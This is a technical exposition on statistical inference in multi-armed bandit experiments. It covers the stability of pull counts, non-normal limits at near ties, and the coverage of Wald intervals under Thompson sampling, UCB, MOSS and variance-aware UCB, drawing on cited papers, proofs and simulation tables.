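Praharaj and Khamaru describe stability as "sufficient and nearly necessary" for a central limit theorem in bandits, though they state that necessity has not been proved. Their supporting examples are two-batch versions of epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Zhang, Janson and Murphy showed in 2020 that these algorithms can lead to non-normal limits, and Praharaj and Khamaru prove that all three are unstable. The examples show that instability can prevent a normal limit, but not that it always does.

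An unstable pull count does not always prevent a normal limit. The rule that ignores rewards is one counterexample. In another, the count depends on the arm's own rewards. This second rule pulls each of two arms once, then gives arm 1 70% of the remaining rounds if its first reward was positive and 30% otherwise. Arm 1 is unstable, since its count is near 0.7T or 0.3T depending on that reward. But the later rewards are independent of the count, and a single reward hardly affects an average of thousands, so the standardized error still has a normal limit.

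In the two-stage trial described earlier, arm 1 has the same two possible pull counts, but the count carries a good deal of information about the arm's total error.

### An unstable arm with valid intervals

Those counterexamples are artificial. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB*, found the same phenomenon in an algorithm designed to keep regret low. It has two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon known in advance. In each round it picks the arm with the larger index, which for an arm with n pulls is

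μ̂_a + max( s_a √(c/n), c/n ), where c = ρ ln T and ρ > 1 is fixed.

UCB1 gives two arms with the same number of pulls the same exploration bonus, whereas this rule gives a smaller bonus to an arm whose rewards vary little.

Let arm 1 be the better arm. Fan and colleagues prove that arm 2's count is always stable, while arm 1's count is unstable if and only if three things hold together along some sequence of horizons:

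- the gap Δ differs from σ_2 √(c/T) by no more than a constant multiple of σ_2/√T;
- σ_1/σ_2 is at most a constant multiple of c^(−3/4), so the better arm's rewards are far less variable;
- c³/(T σ_2²) stays bounded, so the inferior arm's variance is not too small.

In this situation the inferior arm, arm 2, gets almost all the rounds. Its bonus after nearly T pulls is about σ_2 √(c/T), which just offsets its lower mean, so the two arms' indices are nearly equal. Arm 1's index has very little noise, so the error in arm 2's sample mean determines how many rounds arm 1 gets.

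The simulation has a horizon of 100 million and ρ = 2. Arm 2's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and arm 1's is about 0.50025 plus or minus 0.0084. Setting the two indices equal gives arm 1's approximate pull count. Arm 1 gets about 1 million pulls if arm 2's sample mean is exactly right, about 10 million if it is one standard error too low, and about 370,000 if it is one standard error too high. Arm 2 gets at least 90 million pulls in all three cases, so its count varies much less in relative terms, and that relative variation vanishes as the horizon grows.

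The pull counts can be unstable only if the gap between the arms' means shrinks with the horizon at a particular rate. Both counts are therefore stable for any fixed pair of reward distributions with a positive gap and a noisy inferior arm. They are also stable whenever rewards are binary, even if the success rates change with the horizon.

Despite the instability, the Wald intervals for μ_1, μ_2 and μ_1 − μ_2 all have the right coverage in the limit, provided that each arm's pull count times its reward variance tends to infinity. The proof for μ_1 uses an imaginary second algorithm:

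1. The imaginary algorithm sees the same arm 2 rewards as the real one, but it knows arm 1's true mean and variance and uses them in place of the estimates. Its number of arm 1 pulls, M, therefore depends only on arm 2's rewards and is independent of arm 1's.
2. The error in the real algorithm's index for arm 1 is small compared with the bonus, at all pull counts at once. The two algorithms therefore pull arm 1 almost equally often, and N_1/M converges to 1 in probability.
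3. Now suppose that someone reveals all of arm 2's rewards before the experiment starts. M is then known from the outset, while each new reward from arm 1 still has mean μ_1 and variance σ_1² given this information.
4. M can therefore serve as the reference count. The conditional variances add up to N_1/M, which converges to 1, and the martingale central limit theorem applies.

So the reference count can differ between repetitions, as long as it is known before the arm's own errors begin to accumulate. The argument is simpler for the difference μ_1 − μ_2. Arm 2's sample mean has a far larger standard error than arm 1's, so the standardized error of the difference comes almost entirely from arm 2, which is stable.

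### Where the instability shows

The unstable count matters when both arms contribute comparable amounts of error. Consider the target μ_1 + u μ_2, where the weight u is positive and shrinks as the horizon grows. Up to scale, this is the average reward of a fixed policy that picks arm 1 in most rounds and arm 2 in the rest. If Z_1 and Z_2 are the standardized errors of the two arms, the standardized error of the combination is

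(Z_1 + w Z_2) / √(1 + w²),

where w is u times the ratio of arm 2's standard error to arm 1's. More pulls of arm 1 reduce its standard error and so increase w. But arm 1 gets more pulls precisely when arm 2's sample mean is too low. Negative values of Z_2 therefore receive more weight than positive ones, and the combination has a negative average instead of zero. For a suitable sequence of weights, this bias persists at every horizon.

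Fan and colleagues prove that the normal approximation holds uniformly over all weights, including weights that change with the horizon, if and only if arm 1's count is stable. Stability is therefore necessary for a guarantee that covers every weighted combination of the arm means, at least under this algorithm, but an analyst who wants intervals only for the two means and their difference can do without it.

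The table gives the coverage of the 95% Wald intervals over 6,000 runs of the simulation described above, alongside their coverage under an ordinary UCB rule with the bonus √(c/(2n)). For the changing target, u is about 0.08, which corresponds to a policy that picks arm 1 in 92% of rounds.

| Target | Variance-aware UCB | Ordinary UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Better arm's mean, μ_1 | 94.57% | 94.70% |
| Difference, μ_1 − μ_2 | 93.95% | 94.45% |
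| Changing target, μ_1 + u μ_2 | 92.87% | 94.48% |

Each figure has a simulation standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so coverage of 92.87% is clearly below the stated 95%. At a stated 90%, coverage is 85.97%. Under the variance-aware rule, coverage of the interval for the difference is also too low, by about one percentage point, although theory guarantees 95% in the limit. A horizon of 100 million is evidently too short to reach that limit here.

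The proof requires two arms and a value of c that is constant across rounds. Fan and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other index rules, but each rule would need a new description of how its unstable pull counts depend on the rewards.

Correct coverage also does not determine an interval's length. For fixed reward distributions, the ratio of the variance-aware rule's regret to the ordinary rule's tends to 2 max(σ_2², Δ), and the variance-aware rule's interval for the difference in means is longer by a factor of 1/√(2 max(σ_2², Δ)). For the advertisements with click rates of 12% and 10%, σ_2² is 0.09. At very long horizons, the variance-aware rule would lose 18% as many clicks as the ordinary rule, but its interval for the difference would be about 2.4 times as long because it shows the worse advertisement less often.

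## Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy when arms are equal or nearly equal

With two arms and normal rewards, Thompson sampling picks arm 1 with a probability close to Φ(D), where

D = (μ̂_1 − μ̂_2) / (σ √(1/N_1 + 1/N_2))

is the difference between the sample means so far, divided by its standard error. If arm 1 is better by a fixed gap, the standard error shrinks while the difference does not, so D grows without limit and the probability tends to 1. If the arms are tied, the difference shrinks as fast as its standard error. D then remains a random number of ordinary size, however long the experiment runs.

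Suppose an experimenter splits the first t rounds evenly between two tied arms and then switches to Thompson sampling. At the switch, the standardized difference in sample means, D, is standard normal, so the sampling probability Φ(D) is uniform between 0 and 1. It is below 5% or above 95% one time in ten, whether t is 100 or a million.

D also changes slowly. Under an even split, its value after t rounds has a correlation of 0.71 with its value after 2t rounds and 0.1 with its value after 100t rounds. A chance lead therefore tends to last about as many rounds as came before it. Over a long horizon, the sampling probability swings in both directions, but the swings never average out because the last few take up most of the rounds.

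Epsilon-greedy responds only to the sign of D. If the experimenter alternated between two tied arms, the lead would follow a random walk. By the arcsine law, one of them would then lead in more than 90% of the rounds with probability 41%, at any long horizon. Epsilon-greedy samples unevenly, which changes the exact figure, but its leads last just as long relative to the horizon. With ε = 0.1, an arm's share of the rounds can end up almost anywhere between 5% and 95%.

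Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, found a case they could solve exactly. They studied Thompson sampling for rewards of 0 or 1, which starts from a uniform prior on each success rate. If both arms always pay 1, an arm with n_1 pulls competes against one with n_2 pulls, and the algorithm picks it with probability

(n_1 + 1) / (n_1 + n_2 + 2).

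Suppose Thompson sampling starts with uniform priors on two arms that always pay 1. After n_1 and n_2 pulls, it chooses arm 1 with probability (n_1 + 1)/(n_1 + n_2 + 2), so each pull makes another pull of the same arm more likely. This is Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The number of times arm 1 is pulled in T rounds, N_1, is therefore exactly uniform on 0, 1, …, T, and with probability about 20%, one of the two identical arms gets less than a tenth of the rounds. If both arms always pay 0, the numerator becomes n_2 + 1, so each pull makes another pull of the same arm less likely, and each arm's share of the rounds converges to one half.

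In these extreme cases the rewards never vary, so all the randomness comes from the algorithm's draws and every sample mean equals the true mean. Kalvit and Zeevi also simulated a case with noisy rewards, in which arm 1 always pays 0.5 and arm 2 pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 20,000 experiments of 10,000 rounds each, the standardized error of arm 2's sample mean was clearly non-normal under Gaussian Thompson sampling.

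### Least squares in batched experiments

Many experiments update their sampling probabilities only between batches, for example once a week for all users of an app. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, fixed the number of batches and let the number of rounds in each one grow. They studied the least-squares estimate of μ_1 − μ_2, which here is the difference between the sample means. Deshpande and colleagues had conjectured that this estimate is not asymptotically normal when the arms are tied.

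Zhang and colleagues studied bandit algorithms that keep every sampling probability between c and 1 − c for some constant c > 0, which is known as clipping. They assumed that all rewards have the same variance and bounded fourth moments. Under epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound rules, they proved that the standardized error of the difference is normal in the limit when the gap is nonzero, but not when it is zero. They state the zero-gap result for two batches of Thompson sampling with normal rewards, an even split in the first batch and standard normal priors, and they prove similar results for the other algorithms.

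When the arm means differ, one large batch is enough to identify the better arm, and Thompson sampling then picks it with the highest probability that clipping allows. With 25 batches and c = 0.05, the better arm's share of all rounds tends to the constant (0.5 + 24 × 0.95)/25, or 93.2%, as batch size grows. When the means are equal, the sampling probability in the second batch is Φ(D), where D is computed from the first batch. This probability is uniformly distributed apart from the clipping, and a larger batch does not make it less random.

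A short calculation shows how this affects the interval. After two equal batches, the standardized error of the difference can be written as

Z = c_D D + √(1 − c_D²) W,

where W is fresh standard normal noise. The weight c_D² on the first batch is 1/2 if the second batch splits evenly and 2/3 if it goes entirely to one arm, because a one-sided batch adds less information about the difference. Thompson sampling splits most unevenly when D is extreme. Extreme first-batch differences therefore keep more weight than moderate ones, and Z has heavier tails than a normal variable. By numerical integration, with negligible clipping, the 95% interval for the difference covers about 94.5%.

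This resembles the earlier rule of dropping an arm only when it is far behind, which also preserved the large errors. Epsilon-greedy favors the leading arm equally whether its lead is small or large. With two batches, it is the two-stage trial that Hadad and colleagues describe, where the leader's 90% share corresponds to ε = 0.2. In that trial c_D is constant, so when the two arms are tied, the interval for their difference keeps its 95% coverage even though the individual arms' errors are not normal.

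More batches remove this protection. In simulations with 25 batches of 100 rounds, tied arms and standard normal rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that the standardized difference departed visibly from the normal curve, including under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. In another 100,000 simulated experiments, with batches of 25 and probabilities clipped to between 10% and 90%, the usual 5% test rejected the true hypothesis of no gap more than 5% of the time. In their simulations of Thompson sampling with small positive gaps and 25 batches, the 95% intervals covered less than 95% when the gap was small relative to the noise. They propose standardizing each batch separately before combining the batches.

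Clipping keeps each arm's share away from 0 and 1 but does not make it converge, and the theorem about tied arms applies to a clipped algorithm too. This is a problem for the advice in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a review of adaptive trial designs. The review justifies standard tests by the condition that each arm's share converges to a constant strictly between 0 and 1, and it recommends clipping as a simple way to meet that condition.

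### The limit law under fully sequential Thompson sampling

Han analysed Gaussian Thompson sampling that updates after every round, with any number of arms and fixed gaps. An arm's pull count is stable if and only if the arm is suboptimal or uniquely best, and its standardized error then has a standard normal limit. If k arms tie for the best mean, their standardized errors instead share a limit that depends only on k. Han proves that this limit exists and that the tied arms' pull counts stay random. The evidence that the limit is not normal comes from simulation, because its distribution has no known formula, but the simulated departure from normality is large.

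The algorithm picks a suboptimal arm only when that arm's random draw exceeds the best mean, which becomes rare once the gap Δ between the two means is several times the arm's standard error. It picks that arm about 2σ² ln T / Δ² times, regardless of the noise in a particular run. When arms are tied, there is no gap, so noise alone determines which one the algorithm favours.

For the tied arms, Han describes the experiment by a stochastic differential equation, a rule for how a quantity changes from one instant to the next when part of the change is random. Let u_a be arm a's share of the rounds so far, and let w_a be its total error divided by σ and by the square root of the number of rounds. For each tied arm,

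du_a = (p_a − u_a) ds,  dw_a = −½ w_a ds + √p_a dB_a.

Here s is the logarithm of the number of rounds, p_a is the current sampling probability, and the B_a are independent Brownian motions. The probability p_a depends only on the shares and errors of the tied arms. The first part moves an arm's share toward its current sampling probability. In the second part, old errors shrink relative to the growing number of rounds, while new noise enters at a rate set by how often the algorithm picks the arm.

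The standardized error is w_a/√u_a. When the sampling probability p_a is close to zero, w_a and √u_a shrink at the same rate, so the standardized error does not change. When p_a is large, new noise replaces the old. Arms with low sample means get small sampling probabilities, so negative errors last longer than positive ones and the distribution of the standardized error is skewed to the left.

The equation does not contain the horizon, σ or the common mean. The pair (u_a, w_a) keeps changing as s increases, but its distribution approaches a stationary distribution that does not depend on the starting point. Han proves that this stationary distribution is unique, and it gives the limit law for long experiments.

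The table shows Han's simulated quantiles of the standardized error, with the normal values in the first row. The last column gives the approximate coverage of the ordinary 95% Wald interval with known σ, calculated by interpolating between those quantiles.

| Tied best arms | 2.5% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 97.5% | Wald coverage (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −1.96 | −1.64 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.96 | 95% |
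| 2 | −2.57 | −2.20 | −0.22 | 1.57 | 1.90 | 90.4% |
| 3 | −2.52 | −2.19 | −0.30 | 1.50 | 1.84 | 90.5% |
| 4 | −2.52 | −2.18 | −0.34 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 90.7% |
| 5 | −2.53 | −2.19 | −0.36 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 90.7% |
| 6 | −2.51 | −2.17 | −0.37 | 1.44 | 1.78 | 91.0% |

The Wald interval misses the true mean about twice as often as its nominal error rate, usually because it lies too low. With two tied arms, it falls entirely below the true mean in about 7.4% of experiments and entirely above it in about 2.2%. Adding more tied arms shifts the distribution further left but barely changes the coverage.

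Han checked coverage in two settings with a horizon of 20,000 and σ = 1. The first had two tied arms and two others with gaps of 0.5 and 1, and the second had three tied arms and the same two others. Wald intervals fell well short of 95% coverage for the tied arms, while intervals based on the quantiles above had good coverage for every arm. Each setting had only 100 repetitions, so an estimated coverage near 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, and the quantile table is better evidence of how far Wald coverage falls below 95%.

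The inferior arms in that simulation should get roughly 79 and 20 pulls by the formula above. A rough calculation suggests that their counts still vary widely between runs at T = 20,000. Thompson sampling keeps pulling an inferior arm until the arm's sample mean plus about √(2 ln T) standard errors falls below the best mean. That multiple is 4.45 at this horizon, so an error of one standard error in the sample mean changes the count by 40% to 50%.

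### Intervals with corrected critical values

For two tied arms, the table says that

P( −2.57 ≤ √N_a (μ̂_a − μ_a)/σ ≤ 1.90 ) ≈ 0.95.

Solving for μ_a gives an interval from μ̂_a − 1.90 σ/√N_a to μ̂_a + 2.57 σ/√N_a. It extends further upward because the sample mean is more often too low. For an arm with 2,500 pulls, a sample mean of 0.50 and σ = 1, the interval runs from 0.462 to 0.551, which is 14% longer than the Wald interval of 0.461 to 0.539.

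Han's printed formula puts the 2.57 at the lower end and the 1.90 at the upper end. The order matters because the distribution is asymmetric. Interpolating in the table suggests that the printed interval covers only about 91%.

To use the correction, an analyst has to know which arms are tied for best. The critical values are ±1.96 for a uniquely best arm, while those for an arm that shares first place come from the row for the number of tied arms. Han's proposed estimate of σ also requires knowing which arms are tied, because it pools the variances of the suboptimal arms, and it is unavailable if all arms are tied.

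An analyst could avoid the choice by taking the wider value at each end, from 1.96 standard errors below the sample mean to 2.57 above, which makes the interval 16% longer than the Wald interval. According to the table, its coverage is at least 95% in the limit for any fixed set of means with up to six tied arms. But this limit does not describe the case that matters most in practice, in which the arms differ by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

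### Near ties at a finite horizon

Two drugs or two advertisements rarely have exactly the same mean. For any fixed gap, however small, the algorithm eventually consistently favors the better arm, and the normal limit holds. But the horizon needed for the normal approximation to be accurate grows as the gap shrinks, and no single horizon is long enough for all gaps.

In the earlier two-batch example, each arm first gets n samples, and the arm with the higher sample mean then gets all of a much larger second batch. Coverage for the better arm in this example depends only on the gap between the true means divided by σ√(2/n).

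| Gap | n = 200 | n = 2,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 93.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.032σ | 94.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| 0.01σ | 94.8% | 94.5% | 93.8% |

For the fixed gap in each row, coverage eventually reaches 95% as the sample grows. But at every sample size in the table, coverage is 93.8% at some gap, and that gap is smaller for larger samples. Coverage in this example is good when the arms are exactly tied, so good coverage at a tie doesn't guarantee good coverage near one.

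A confidence interval has a pointwise guarantee if, for each fixed gap between the arm means, its coverage tends to 95% as the horizon grows. It has a uniform guarantee if the lowest coverage over all gaps at a given horizon tends to at least 95% as that horizon grows. An experimenter who doesn't know the gap needs the uniform guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that least squares cannot provide this guarantee under the usual bandit algorithms, because the limiting distribution is normal at every non-zero gap but not at zero. For any batch size and noise level, a normal curve approximates the error distribution poorly at some non-zero gap.

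Zhang, Janson and Murphy returned to this distinction in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021), which proposes weighted estimates as a remedy. They stress that undercoverage near ties need not improve as the horizon grows, and they construct a variant of Thompson sampling to separate the two kinds of guarantee. The variant samples two arms with equal probability while their estimated means are within a small threshold of each other, and otherwise follows Thompson sampling. The threshold shrinks over time, but more slowly than 1/√t, because otherwise noise alone would keep pushing the gap between tied arms' estimated means above it.

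The variant is called Thompson Sampling Hodges, after Joseph Hodges's estimator, which replaces a sample mean with zero when it lies within n^(−1/4) of zero. For large n, this estimator is much more accurate than the sample mean when the true mean is zero and equally accurate at any other fixed value, but it performs badly when the true mean is near the threshold, which moves toward zero as n grows.

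The problem shows up in a simplified version that checks the threshold only once, halfway through. Suppose σ = 1, the horizon is 10,000 and the threshold is T^(−1/4) = 0.1. After an even first half, the difference between the sample means has a standard error of 0.028. If the arms are tied, their sample means almost never differ by 0.1, so the even split continues. If the gap is 0.2, the sample means almost always differ by more than 0.1, so the better arm gets most of the remaining rounds. In both cases the pull counts are predictable. If the gap is 0.1, either outcome can occur, each with probability one half, depending on the noise. At a horizon of 100 million the threshold is 0.01, and the same happens with a gap of 0.01. The normal limit therefore holds at a tie and at every fixed gap, but at each horizon there is some gap for which the pull counts remain random.

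### Gaps that shrink with the horizon

Under ordinary Thompson sampling, the troublesome gaps are of order 1/√T. Let Δ = h/√T for fixed h. At the horizon, the gap adds (h/σ)√(u_1 u_2) to D, where u_1 and u_2 are the arms' shares of the rounds. With an even split this equals h/(2σ), and the noise in D has a standard deviation of about 1, so the gap's contribution stays in the same proportion to the noise at every horizon. For click rates near 10%, h = 2σ corresponds to a gap of 0.6 percentage points at T = 10,000 and 0.06 points at T = 1 million.

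*Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments* (Wager and Xu, 2021; later revised by Kuang and Wager) derives the limit of the whole experiment at this scale. Time runs from 0 to 1 as the fraction of the horizon completed, and each arm's mean is measured in units of 1/√T. In the limit, an arm's pull count grows at the rate of its current sampling probability. Its total reward grows at that rate times its mean, plus Brownian noise whose variance accumulates at the same rate as the pull count. The sampling probability depends on the counts and totals, so noise early in the experiment still affects sampling near the end. The result requires sampling probabilities that change smoothly with the data, so it does not apply to epsilon-greedy or upper confidence bound rules, which switch abruptly from one arm to another.

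Fan and Glynn (2021), in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, independently derived the same kind of limit for Gaussian Thompson sampling by a more direct argument. They explain the scale by noting that telling arms apart requires standard errors comparable to the gaps, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls. If T is of that order, the experiment ends just as the arms are becoming distinguishable.

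They also show that, at this scale, versions of Thompson sampling built for many other reward distributions have the same limit as the Gaussian version, as does an algorithm that picks arms by bootstrap resampling of past rewards instead of drawing from a posterior distribution. This suggests that Han's skewed law may also describe Thompson sampling with binary rewards at long horizons, when the success rate is strictly between 0 and 1. Han lists characterizing that algorithm's instability in terms of noise as an open problem.

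The start of the experiment is hard to analyze in both papers because sampling probabilities can swing sharply while there is little data. Fan and Glynn assume either a prior whose variance shrinks like 1/T or an initial period with fixed sampling probabilities, which can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the horizon. Wager and Xu also treat the usual wide prior, but in that case the equation may have more than one solution. In a version with a single uncertain arm, they prove that a wide prior lets the better arm's sampling probability swing between very high and very low values, even when h is large.

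These limits explain why a longer horizon cannot restore the Wald interval's coverage near a tie. The distribution of the standardized error depends on h = √T Δ, which stays constant if the gap Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Both papers use their limits to study regret, so finding the interval's coverage as a function of h would need a separate calculation. The two-batch table suggests that coverage is not necessarily lowest at h = 0.

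The data cannot determine h either. An analyst can estimate it by √T times the observed difference in sample means, but the error of that estimate has a standard deviation of at least 2σ at every horizon, even when the arms are sampled equally often. An observed difference of 20 standard errors rules out a near tie for practical purposes. A difference of one or two is compatible with h = 0 and also with values of h for which the error distribution is quite different. Testing for a tie first and then choosing between ±1.96 and Han's quantiles has the same problem, because near ties pass the test only some of the time.

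### Why the ordinary bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of an error by resampling the observed data, is often used when a normal approximation looks doubtful. Zhang and colleagues note that its validity relies on uniform convergence, which fails here.

The simplest bootstrap draws N_a rewards with replacement from the N_a observed for an arm, computes their average and repeats this many times. The averages are approximately normal around μ̂_a with standard deviation s_a/√N_a, so the resulting interval is almost the same as the Wald interval. For two tied arms under Thompson sampling, it too would cover the true mean only about 90% of the time, because the resampling holds the pull count fixed and doesn't reproduce the count's dependence on the rewards.

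Rerunning the whole algorithm on simulated arms whose means equal the observed sample means reproduces the adaptive sampling, but with the wrong gap between arms. If the real arms are tied and their sample means happen to differ by two standard errors, every simulated experiment has a true gap of two standard errors, and the simulated errors follow the distribution for that gap instead of the one for a tie. A longer horizon brings the estimated gap closer to zero, but the size of gap that affects the error distribution shrinks at the same rate, so the mismatch remains.

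## Upper confidence bound algorithms and the size of the exploration bonus

Under Thompson sampling, a chance lead between tied arms can last for most of the experiment. An upper confidence bound algorithm corrects such leads, because every pull of the leading arm shrinks that arm's exploration bonus. The algorithm pulls the arm with the largest index, which is the sample mean plus the bonus:

μ̂_a + f/√N_a.

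In UCB1, f = √(2 ln t), which is 4.29 at round 10,000. Other versions use a different f, and its size largely determines whether Wald intervals computed afterwards reach their nominal coverage.

### Equal indices fix the pull counts

The algorithm pulls the arm with the largest index until the shrinking bonus brings that index below another arm's, so all the indices stay close together. Suppose for the moment that every sample mean equals its arm mean, and let arm 1 be the best arm. Setting the indices equal gives

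1/√N_a = 1/√N_1 + Δ_a/f.

The counts must also sum to T, which determines N_1 and therefore every other count. For two arms under UCB1 and a horizon of 10,000, the solutions are as follows.

| Gap | Pulls of the worse arm | f²/Δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | – |
| 0.01 | 4,190 | 184,000 |
| 0.03 | 2,830 | 20,500 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 1,840 |
| 0.3 | 156 | 205 |

If the gap Δ is large, 1/√N_1 is negligible and the worse arm gets about f²/Δ² pulls. This approximation fails when Δ is so small that f²/Δ² exceeds the horizon.

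UCB1's pull counts change smoothly with the gap between the arm means, even near a tie. At T = 10,000, a gap of 0.01 equals 1/√T, the scale at which Thompson sampling's pull counts stay random. With the same gap, UCB1 gives roughly 58% of pulls to the better arm and 42% to the other.

Kalvit and Zeevi first proved that the counts follow this pattern when rewards are noisy. For two arms, the better arm's share of the rounds converges to one half if the gap is much smaller than √(ln T/T), and to 1 if the gap is much larger. In between, it converges to a constant that depends on the ratio of the gap to √(ln T/T). They suspect that slow convergence misled earlier researchers into conjecturing that the shares stay random.

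### Why noise cannot move the counts far

*Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) gives a short proof for any fixed number of arms. With σ = 1, let W be the largest absolute standardized error that any arm's sample mean reaches at any sample size up to T. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest fluctuations of a running average, W is roughly √(2 ln ln T).

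When the algorithm pulls arm a for the last time, arm a's index is at least as large as arm 1's. The sample means are within W/√N_a and W/√N_1 of the arm means. Apart from the one pull in question, this gives

(f + W)/√N_a ≥ (f − W)/√N_1 + Δ_a.

Arm 1's count can only grow afterwards, which lowers the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds at the horizon. The same comparison at arm 1's last pull gives

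(f − W)/√N_a ≤ (f + W)/√N_1 + Δ_a.

If f grows faster than √(2 ln ln T), then W/f tends to zero. The two inequalities then converge to the equation for noiseless rewards, so every arm is stable. UCB1 meets this condition, since √(2 ln T) grows faster than √(2 ln ln T). Kalvit and Zeevi had already remarked that bonuses smaller than UCB1's would suffice, as long as they grow faster than the iterated logarithm.

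The theorem holds even if the gaps change with the horizon, provided they remain small compared with √(ln T). It therefore covers near ties, where the normal approximation can fail under Thompson sampling. Khamaru and Zhang also allow the number of arms to grow with T, but more slowly than any power of T, if a fixed fraction of the arms are close to the best.

These results describe very long experiments. At a horizon of 10,000 rounds, √(2 ln ln T) is 2.1, about half of UCB1's f, so the two inequalities guarantee only that the counts of two tied arms are within a factor of 8.6 of each other. At 100 million rounds, the factor is still 5.4. The proof's bound on the noise holds with probability at least 1 − 6/ln T, which is 35% at 10,000 rounds. Actual counts vary much less than these bounds allow.

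### The rate of the normal approximation

Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits*, bounded the error of the normal approximation at a finite horizon, for normal rewards with a known standard deviation. They compare the algorithm with a noiseless version that divides the rounds continuously, and show that each real count stays close to its noiseless counterpart on average. For UCB1 with a fixed number of arms and bounded gaps, the probability that the standardized error lies below any given value differs from the normal probability by at most a constant times

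(ln ln T / ln T)^(1/6).

This quantity is 0.79 at 10,000 rounds and 0.74 at 100 million, before it is multiplied by the theorem's unspecified constant. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound has no practical value at such horizons. It is useful in theory because it depends on the gaps only through the largest one, and so gives a uniform guarantee over all gaps up to a given size, which Thompson sampling lacks.

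The bonus can be much smaller for stability than for low average regret. Han and colleagues consider a bonus with f = σ(ln ln T)^0.51, which grows slightly faster than the √(ln ln T) rate in the law of the iterated logarithm. With fixed gaps, the regret in a typical run is then only about (ln ln T)^1.02, up to a constant. The average regret is still at least of order ln T, because in rare runs the algorithm hardly pulls the best arm for a long time.

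### Bonuses that fade late in the experiment

UCB1's worst-case regret grows like √(T ln T) as the horizon T increases, whereas the best achievable rate is √T. An algorithm that attains the best rate is called minimax optimal. For two arms and T = 10,000, Kalvit and Zeevi's formula gives a worst gap of about 0.057, with a regret of about 97.

MOSS attains it by reducing the bonus of arms that already have many pulls. Its index is

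μ̂_a + √( max(0, ln(T/(K N_a))) / N_a ).

With two arms and T = 10,000, the numerator that replaces f is 1.98 after 100 pulls of an arm, 0.83 after 2,500 and zero from 5,000 onwards. When each arm receives a fixed share of the rounds, this numerator does not grow with the horizon.

Praharaj and Khamaru proved that this makes MOSS unstable when all arms have the same reward distribution. Their theorem covers any algorithm that pulls the arm with the largest index, under three conditions:

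- The indices depend only on the arms' sample means and pull counts.
- An arm's index does not rise while the arm goes unpulled.
- If the early rounds are divided roughly evenly, every later bonus lies between two fixed multiples of 1/√N_a.

With some extra arguments, the result extends to eight relatives of MOSS: Anytime-MOSS, Vanilla-MOSS, OC-UCB, ADA-UCB, KL-MOSS, KL-UCB++, KL-UCB-Switch and Anytime KL-UCB-Switch. The last four compute their indices from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For these four, the theorem also requires a condition that holds, for example, when the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

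The proof is by contradiction, and two identical arms are enough to illustrate it. If the algorithm were stable, the arms would have nearly equal counts, so each would have about T/8 pulls after T/4 rounds. For some constant c, let μ − c/√T be a threshold slightly below the common mean μ. Suppose that after T/4 rounds arm 2's index is below this threshold, and that arm 1's index stays above it until the end.

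The algorithm pulls arm 1 in the next round. Arm 2's index cannot rise without new data, so it stays below the line, and the algorithm pulls arm 1 in every remaining round. Arm 1 ends with at least three quarters of the pulls instead of half.

The probability of this event does not vanish as T grows, because under MOSS arm 2's standard error, its bonus and its distance from the line are all of order 1/√T, so their ratios do not depend on the horizon. At T/8 pulls, the numerator of the MOSS bonus is √(ln 4), or 1.18. With σ = 1 and c = 1, arm 2's index is below the line if its standardized error is below −1.53. If we treat the count as fixed, this has probability 6.3% at every horizon. With UCB1's numerator of 4.29, the standardized error would have to be below −4.65, which has a probability of about two in a million, and this probability would tend to zero as T grew.

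Arm 1's index must also stay above the line for the rest of the experiment. Its count grows from about T/8 to at most 7T/8 in that time, which is less than three doublings, so its sample mean has only a limited number of chances to fall below the line, however large T is. The probability of the whole event therefore stays above some positive number, which contradicts stability.

Instability alone does not prove that Wald intervals fail, but Praharaj and Khamaru found undercoverage in simulations. They ran MOSS and its relatives 5,000 times each on two arms with standard normal rewards and a horizon of 10,000. Arm 1's share of the pulls varied widely between runs, and they describe "substantial undercoverage" of the Wald interval in every case. They plot the coverage but do not give numbers in the text. UCB1's sample means looked normal in the same setting.

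The intervals probably undercover for the same reason as in the earlier example, where an arm is dropped only when it is far behind. Under MOSS, a tied arm stops being pulled when its sample mean is low enough to outweigh the bonus, so the errors that become permanent tend to be large. MOSS also makes this comparison in every round, so an arm has many chances to be dropped. The theorem covers only exact ties, and Praharaj and Khamaru leave open how the instability depends on the gap.

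### The bias that remains under a stable algorithm

A stable algorithm's pull counts still respond to noise at any finite horizon. Suppose an arm's sample mean is one standard error too high. To bring the index back down, the bonus must fall by the same amount, σ/√N_a. A relative increase of x in the count lowers f/√N_a by about (x/2) f/√N_a, so the count has to rise by a fraction

x = 2σ/f.

If m arms are tied for best, extra pulls of one leave fewer for the others. The others' bonuses therefore rise, which reduces the response to (2σ/f)(1 − 1/m). The earlier covariance formula then gives the sample mean a bias of −(2σ/f)(1 − 1/m) standard errors.

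Wang and colleagues made this argument rigorous for a broad class of index algorithms. They also showed that the standardized error of a tied arm has an average of about

−(σ/f)(1 − 1/m).

This is half the bias of the sample mean, measured in typical standard errors. Standardizing multiplies each error by √N_a, which tends to be small when the sample mean is low, so negative errors get less weight.

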